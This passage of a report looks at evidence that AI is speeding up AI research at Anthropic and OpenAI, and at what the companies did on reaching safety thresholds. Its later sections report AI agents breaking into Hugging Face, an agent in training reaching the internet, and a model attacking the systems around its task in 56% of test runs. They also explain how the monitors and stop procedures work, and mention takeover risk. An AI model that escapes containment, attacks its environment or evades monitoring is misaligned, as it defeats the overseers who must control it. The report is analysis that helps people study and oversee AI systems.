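The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began, but it was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. That rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but not a one-time increase in model size. dprkay finds it hard not to assume such a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7.

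Hiring is a plausible contributor, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so only an increase in the rate of hiring could explain faster progress. If the company had twice as many researchers as its old rate of growth would have given it, then by the square-root rule, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. New staff also take time to become useful. Doubling the rate of progress without AI would take far more hiring than that.

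*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running page of short posts, raises a more troublesome alternative in a comment on METR's findings. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through problems before they answer. No one credits AI agents with that acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did so similarly in late 2025. The public index can't show whether Anthropic's acceleration came from AI assistance or from its later adoption of the same training method.

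This explains well when the acceleration began, and it fits Anthropic's own view that AI did not cause the 2025 speed-up. It also shows that a change in training can keep progress faster for a long time, so Anthropic's faster trend could have lasted without AI sustaining it. METR saw detailed data on this kind of training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is evidence against nostalgebraist's view, though readers have to trust METR's reading of the data.

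In the interviews, one researcher said that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened, whereas staff now test far more of their ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff saw "signs of life". Employees' estimates of their own speed-up were far higher than METR's figure for overall progress, as expected from the earlier labour calculation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

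### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. One researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration was also redacted, and the published text shows only that it was a factor other than AI.

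Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how the company sped up its research could help others achieve the kind of acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

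The published benchmark trend is therefore only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to show. The unpublished evidence may be stronger, as Mowshowitz believes, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR have good reason to believe that progress roughly doubled, but without that trust they can verify little more than that the public index rose faster, and they cannot check the 80% figure at all.

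There is some reason to trust METR's assessment, because METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. It had already said publicly that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, and on the day it published the assessment, it also criticised the public August report for understating the acceleration. However, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most information about the technology and its risks has come from AI companies.

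### How the November statements fit together

While METR finished its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It revised its prospectus twice, and Zinner compared the three versions with the safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in between.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
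| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had previously missed an acceleration until afterwards |
| 9 November | Safety report on Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

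The last two statements are compatible because the safety report is about a single model, while the amendment is about the pace of progress across models. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff, but an expected doubling of that pace is enough for the amendment's determination. The amendment states that this determination does not rest on what the company has observed from current models.

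Counting expected progress takes into account the delay between research and results. A benchmark score measures a finished model, and much of the research behind that model was done months earlier. If Anthropic waited for several models to confirm a doubling, its research might be moving much faster still by then. Zinner finds the same concern in the filing, where Anthropic describes much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

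METR's estimate is consistent with this. An observed acceleration of 1.9 times is just short of a doubling, and a company that sees the pace still rising has good reason to expect its next models to pass 2. The threshold requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, so it can be met even if AI accounts for only 80% of the acceleration. On 6 November, four days before the second amendment, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

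The choice of baseline is less certain. Anthropic's policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as in its fastest extended period without significant help from AI. METR thought progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. If a new training method rather than AI started the faster trend in late 2025, the early part of that trend might belong in the baseline, and progress would have to be twice as fast as a much higher rate to meet the requirement.

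Anthropic's determination is harder to check than METR's estimate because it depends on forecasts. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so the company first disclosed this important finding about its own research in a document for investors.

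That setting gave Anthropic mixed incentives. A company that sells shares can be sued for concealing a known risk, which encourages early disclosure. Investors may also value a company more highly if they believe its research is accelerating. But Anthropic was disclosing that it had met one of its own danger thresholds, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. METR's independent estimate, published five days earlier, makes it unlikely that the company invented the acceleration.

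### What is known about OpenAI and Google

The evidence from OpenAI and Google is mostly about how their staff use AI rather than the overall pace of their research. OpenAI has published data on what its researchers spend on AI. According to dprkay, daily spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500, which would be nearly $1.9 million over a year of 250 working days. If OpenAI calculated this at the prices customers pay, its own cost could be much lower, perhaps a tenth. Even so, OpenAI would be unlikely to devote so much scarce computing power to agents it considered useless. But spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

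OpenAI and Google have also measured the length of tasks their models can complete in real internal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these results with time horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as those Google measured. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted.

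Part of this gap may come from which people the AI is compared with. METR often times people who are new to a project, so a task that takes them a day might count as an hour's work at OpenAI. The rest is probably because real research is much messier than a benchmark. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to use benchmark trends to predict when AI will be able to run a long research project alone.

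This evidence is weaker against a speed-up that has already happened. METR found that AI at Anthropic was mainly helping people, who can divide their work into short tasks and run many at once. A company could double its pace this way with models that rarely complete more than an hour's work unaided, as long as its researchers can keep choosing good tasks and checking the results.

The public index shows no second acceleration at OpenAI since 2024, though one should be visible if AI agents were now speeding up its research as much as Anthropic's. Anthropic's models are currently improving faster on that index. But much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models, and OpenAI has unreleased models too. Finding out how much they change the trend would require an investigation like METR's at Anthropic.

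## Staff surveys and forecasts

METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to make its estimate, but a company can survey its researchers in a day, and forecasters can revise their dates as soon as new evidence appears. Both methods are also inexpensive, but they collect opinions about how much faster staff work and where the trend leads.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. *When AI builds itself* reports this median but not the spread of answers. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases or the details of the question.

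By early November, staff were informally estimating the uplift from Anthropic's internal models at about 12 times, according to Cotra. It is hard to know from such informal reports whether the people who made them were typical.

The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report had only 16 participants. They estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Without the one answer of 700%, the mean would have been about 115%. One person's answer could change the mean this much, which supports METR's objection to the sample size.

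METR's complaint about coarse questions also matters, because staff who can choose from only a few answers may be unable to report a partial speed-up. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, but METR advised readers to rely on its review of the original version.

The square-root rule gives a rough way to compare the staff's answers with the measured pace of progress. If methods and training compute contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then

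*speed of overall progress = (1 + √labour uplift) / 2*

| When | Who answered | Typical answer | Overall progress it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 16 employees | 2 times | 1.2 times the old rate |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| November 2026 | Staff, informally | 12 times | 2.2 times |

The result for early 2026 fits Amodei's estimate, in a podcast that February, that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15–20%. The later answers look too high. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use AI-driven speed-ups of 1.2 times for May and 1.7 times for November in their calculations. By the same rule, those speed-ups correspond to labour uplifts of about two and six times, half what the staff reported each time.

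Two comparisons are too few to show that staff consistently exaggerate, and Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find would remove most of the gap in November. But if staff do exaggerate by a similar factor each time, the tripling of their answers in about eight months is more informative than the level of those answers.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR (2026) ran a larger survey between February and April. Of the 349 participants, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. METR asked one question about speed, which was how much longer participants' tasks would have taken without AI. It asked three about value, such as how many months a participant would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's.

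The median answer for speed was three times, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to two times. METR had expected a gap, because people do more of whatever AI speeds up. For example, a researcher might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, while AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours (36 + 120), so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is of little use, the week's work is hardly more valuable than before.

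Anthropic tried to avoid this by asking only about projects staff would have worked on anyway. METR suspects that respondents may still think of the tasks they now do with AI, which would raise their estimates.

People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who know this result well, gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may differ from other people's.

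METR examined the seven participants who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others' claims. Only one participant seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought that person had gained more in quantity than in value. It had too little information about the remaining two.

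METR (2026) also estimated time savings from coding agent logs. For seven of its technical staff in January, the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code. These are soft upper limits on the real gain because they exclude work the staff did without the agent.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey. Those who did may have unusual views on AI, and enthusiasts have an obvious reason to take part, so the survey is more likely to overstate AI's benefit. METR's programmer trials are more likely to understate it, because people who didn't want to work without AI stayed away.

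The participants' view of the trend may be more useful than any single figure. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. By these estimates, the value added by AI more than tripled in the first year, from 0.3 to 1.0, but would grow by only half in the second. If it tripled again, their work would be about four times as valuable as it would be without AI.

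METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and survey enough people. It also suggests asking managers, who may be able to judge what the company gains better than individual researchers can.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project published its update on 10 November, five days after METR's report. The update forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

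All the forecasters in the group now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers choose to slow down substantially. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, previously gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report influenced the group more than any other evidence.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
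| Extend the recent pace of progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's own model and keep only results that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 (median) |

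These dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent. Several use METR's estimate or reports from Anthropic's staff, so an error in either would move more than one date.

The February 2027 date, which comes from the group's own model, is the hardest to trust. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. To move from 4% to even odds, someone who believed the model would need evidence 24 times as likely under such a speed-up as under a smaller one. METR's estimate may not be that strong, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3-fold. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had probably been wrong but could not establish where. They still used it to produce the date, keeping only the runs that had been very unlikely under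 the model.

The forecast also conflicts with test results on research judgement. In the typical run that the group kept, AI already chose research directions as well as a median researcher in September 2026. Yet the newest models did about as well as guessing on TASTE, which tests the ability to choose between research proposals. TASTE covers only safety research, so it does not refute the forecast, but if its results hold for AI research generally, SAR is further away than the forecast implies.

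Sentinel, the other forecasting group to make a large change, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*. When two groups react to the same report, their agreement does not provide a second measurement of how fast research is going. A forecast adds to the data an assumption about how the trend will continue, which turns a rate into a date and helps with planning. For example, if SAR arrives in September 2027, Anthropic will publish only two or three more regular Risk Reports before then.

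### Forecasters who expect later dates

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report. Past measurements are noisy, and small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can move the date a long way.

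Suppose that SAR is three years away at today's pace. If the pace stays constant, SAR arrives in late 2029, 36 months from now. It arrives in about 19 months if the pace doubles every year, and in about 14 months if it doubles every six months. Forecasters who agree completely about the present could therefore predict arrival dates almost two years apart.

Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more alarmed than the AI Futures Project and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

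The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported in July that experts rejected a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "we are now, like, in the singularity", because AI cannot yet learn as it works or make itself smarter. This is a good objection to Altman's claim but a weaker one to the November forecasts, because a company can speed up its research by training one fixed model after another, even if none of them learns as it works.

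Anthropic has listed more specific reasons why progress might stall. Good research judgement may not come from more data and computing power, in which case developers would need a new idea. Chips or electricity could run short. Speeding up one part of the work can also create a bottleneck in another, as happened with code review at Anthropic. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. That is fair evidence about the near future, but the abilities that are hardest to measure are also the most likely to hold research back.

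### Who expected the speed-up

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. That was the forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. By November, their estimate of the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

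Between these points the group revised its forecasts more than once. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's dates later. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The result to which their model had given a probability of less than 4% came less than three months later.

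The group deserves credit for publishing numbers that others can check and for taking the possibility seriously early. But the size and frequency of the changes suggest that its current dates could also move by a year or more. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows this question closely, was also surprised, because he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have reacted months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going.

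Most other forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

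AI company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, expecting events slightly too early. Todd found that events they expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months. The leaders have a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but they also see unreleased models, and over this period their better information seems to have mattered more than the bias.

Todd's comparison relies heavily on benchmarks and company revenue. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Their record therefore gives good reason to distrust forecasts that improvements in test performance will come late, but weaker reason to distrust forecasts that changes that depend on whole organisations will come late.

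### Forecasts of harm

For weapons and cyberattack, the closest available forecasts estimate the chance of catastrophe in general, not how much AI will help states. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. AI could help states a great deal without a catastrophe occurring, because a catastrophe also requires a state to use what it has built. The 0.3% is therefore not a forecast that models will stay below the weapons thresholds.

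Forecasts of uplift to states are difficult to check because governments hide their weapons programmes. Forecasters could instead predict a public event, such as Anthropic declaring that a model has reached CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. That would partly be a forecast of Anthropic's judgement, but anyone could check whether it came true.

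## What companies did when a threshold was reached

Declaring that a model has reached a threshold matters only if the company then acts differently. Four cases since May 2025 show how companies' actions compared with what their policies required. In one, Anthropic restricted a model even though its policy set no threshold for the danger involved.

| Case | What the policy required | What the company did | Known cost |
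|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology, May 2025 | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | Switched them on with the release of Claude Opus 4 | Much staff effort |
| Anthropic, cyberattack, April 2026 | Nothing specific | Gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Sales to everyone else |
| OpenAI, cyberattack, August and September 2026 | Safeguards during development and before release | Paused some work, isolated and monitored the rest, restricted access at launch | Weeks of delay and extra computing power |
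| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | Security research, logging, tests of behaviour and reporting, but no pause | Declared the threshold met, and later paused general releases | Delayed products |

### Anthropic and biological weapons

Anthropic's 2025 policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company first applied these protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. When tests are inconclusive, a threshold needs to trigger protections before the danger is proven, as this one did.

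The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and watches for new ways to evade them. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken.

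Anthropic also relaxed the standard on 14 May, eight days before it had to meet it for the release. The revised standard covered fewer of the insiders who might steal the weights. The company gave reasons for the change, but outsiders could not tell whether it would have done the same without a launch approaching.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, its main protection against biological misuse. These protections began in late May 2025, so the gap must have been open throughout the winter of 2025–26, including in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report. The gap is not evidence that anyone misused a model, and Anthropic had other protections, including the models' own refusals.

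The policy requires Risk Reports to describe noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the safeguards in earlier reports, but it sets no penalty for a departure. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked. A company can therefore fully comply with its policy on launch day and still lack part of a safeguard for most of the following year.

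### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used free software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's policy did not require this restriction, because it had no threshold for cyberattack. The model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws that Anthropic wanted the people responsible for important software to find and fix them first. The company offered participants up to $100 million of free use.

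Anthropic's decision to limit access to the model is some evidence that companies sometimes hold back a model even when no written policy forces them to. But without a threshold, outsiders had no standard for judging whether Anthropic had chosen the right participants or when it should widen access. Anthropic could also keep using the model in its own research.

By November, Anthropic was pairing Claude Fable 5.2, a version for general use, with the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. An exceptional decision about one model had become a regular way of releasing models, but the company still had no cyber threshold for deciding when to use it.

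### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of models at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them. It tightened these safeguards because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and because it concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra. The effects of the two events overlap, so changes that the break-in caused can easily be mistaken for effects of the threshold.

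After the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from doing work that could involve running code or reaching the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, on its newest models intended for release.

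In response to the Astra finding, OpenAI paused all Astra work that did not meet its stronger security rules and extended its new monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. For other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, that monitoring was required only in reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

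The new rules separate risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, so that a single failure should not let a model out. OpenAI also uses its own models to attack these barriers and look for weaknesses. The company acknowledged that the work came at "great cost" and delayed its research.

Monitoring begins with detectors that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more capable AI systems, which review the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical barrier, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

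OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored inference (running a model to produce text or actions) uses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the 20% applies only to monitored inference. If monitored inference used half of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would add 10% to the total. That is still a substantial amount of compute for a company short of chips.

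OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, less than six weeks after discovering the break-in. It was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, when it formally rated Astra Critical. Most of the delay came before that rating because OpenAI had acted as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. If it had waited to be certain, it might have trained Astra for several more weeks with weaker security.

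Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The requirement leaves the company a lot of freedom because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. On 7 August, the company announced its finding and its stricter rules in the same statement, so Astra work that met the rules could continue.

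### The conditions of Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters could still stop some of the requests Astra did not refuse.

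OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried to attack the systems around its task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This supports the decision to release Astra. However, OpenAI had concentrated on teaching Astra to respect such limits, so the result is weaker evidence about misbehaviour the company had not anticipated.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt customers' legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The precautions do not seem to have reduced demand much. Eight days after the launch, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that OpenAI had suspended new subscriptions to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power.

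### A second pause and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI paused again in September, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and tests of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

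By September, OpenAI was detecting misbehavior much faster than in the summer, when agents had misbehaved for almost two months before the company understood what was happening. Staff were slower to order a stop. If the September alert was of the most serious kind, they took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rules allowed. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it automatically stops work when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is the more important improvement because most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

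OpenAI has not yet turned these practices into a revised Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. In mid-November, OpenAI was still rating new models against its April 2025 definitions. It has described its newer controls in separate publications, so outsiders cannot yet tell which of them a future threshold would require.

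### What Anthropic's research threshold requires

When Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, its policy called for several measures but no halt. Besides logging and searching its development work, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings
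- make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its reward programmes combined
- publish the results in Risk Reports, with outside review

These commitments require staff and money, but most of them would not slow research down. The security projects only have to explore how to reach an unprecedented standard, not actually reach it.

Another possible safeguard, which version 3.4 of the policy does not include, is to require human approval for research decisions. This would add little work while people still choose most of Anthropic's experiments. It would matter more once AI systems started to make those choices, because a person would still have to know what the next model was for and how it was built. But approval would help little if people had to judge hundreds of proposals a day and relied on another AI system to summarise them.

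Anthropic must get outside review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the research threshold. Its oversight trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic must show them everything except what it has to withhold for legal reasons, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers also judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.

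It is unclear whether the November declaration triggers this rule. Because the declaration was not based on any current model, Anthropic could argue that none of its current models is "highly capable". But Anthropic's list of measures for the threshold includes an outside review and does not mention redactions. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and omitting an outside review of it would be hard to reconcile with that list.

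### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic promises to delay its work in two cases. The first is if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model. The second is if all its rivals with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any single safeguard that a rival has shown to be much better, if it can do so at similar cost, but this promise doesn't require a delay.

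None of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic gave this kind of race as its reason for making the promises conditional, and late 2026 looked much like it. A week after Anthropic's declaration, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly be sure that nobody else would soon reach its threshold. There is also no public evidence that all its rivals could make the strong case that the second promise depends on.

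The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic judges that the whole industry poses a high risk, and goes ahead partly because others would create that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the oversight trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

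### Whether a pause should be automatic

Williams and Freund see value in the automatic pause that Anthropic gave up. A pause is costly, so it would be a credible sign that the company considers the danger serious, and it might push governments and rivals to act. If the company instead reported that the risk was unacceptable but carried on, the report would attract less attention. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic was right to drop a promise it was unlikely to keep.

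OpenAI's experience weakens the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. OpenAI interrupted important training twice within about three months and still released Astra to heavy demand. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pauses hurt its competitive position, but the harm was evidently tolerable. Both pauses lasted only weeks, though, and OpenAI knew which barriers it had to repair to end them.

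A pause over automated research has no natural end, because the danger is the pace of progress rather than a particular fault that could be fixed. A pause of a given length also gives up more progress as research accelerates. If research is moving twice as fast as before, a one-month pause gives up what used to be two months of progress. But it also gives safety staff a month to catch up with work that would otherwise have moved that much further ahead.

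A short pause with a fixed purpose would avoid much of this difficulty. Anthropic could, for example, promise not to begin its next large training run until outside reviewers had published their comments. It now allows reviewers 30 days, so this would delay the run by about a month, and readers would have an independent opinion before the company's next major step instead of after it.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be moving in opposite directions. OpenAI was pausing work, while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two were closer by 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, 20 days after its declaration. The policy did not require this pause, but it expressly leaves Anthropic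 free to stop in situations the policy does not list.

Both companies would prefer to slow down together. Gizmodo reported in June that Anthropic thought slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rivals. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate at each level before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified where the level should be or what would count as passing, so companies cannot yet use the proposal to decide when to stop.

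### Who checks the companies

Critics object that the companies write the thresholds, decide whether they have met them and judge their own safeguards. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework". OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of their internal safety group. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

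The companies answer partly by pointing to internal checks. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, protects them from retaliation and does not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions. These checks make it harder to hide a problem from colleagues, but the people who run them work for the company or sit on its board. Anthropic also narrowed one internal check in July. It had shared fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees.

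The companies have also responded by letting in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

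In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

How much these arrangements achieve will depend on what the companies redact. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic lost most of its strongest evidence under terms that let the company remove anything non-public. A narrower right to redact should do less damage, but companies have good reason to treat as trade secrets the facts that matter most for the research threshold, such as how fast their methods are improving. A sensible compromise would be to publish the reviewer's conclusion in full, even when the evidence must stay private, and to let the reviewer state how much the missing evidence affected that conclusion.

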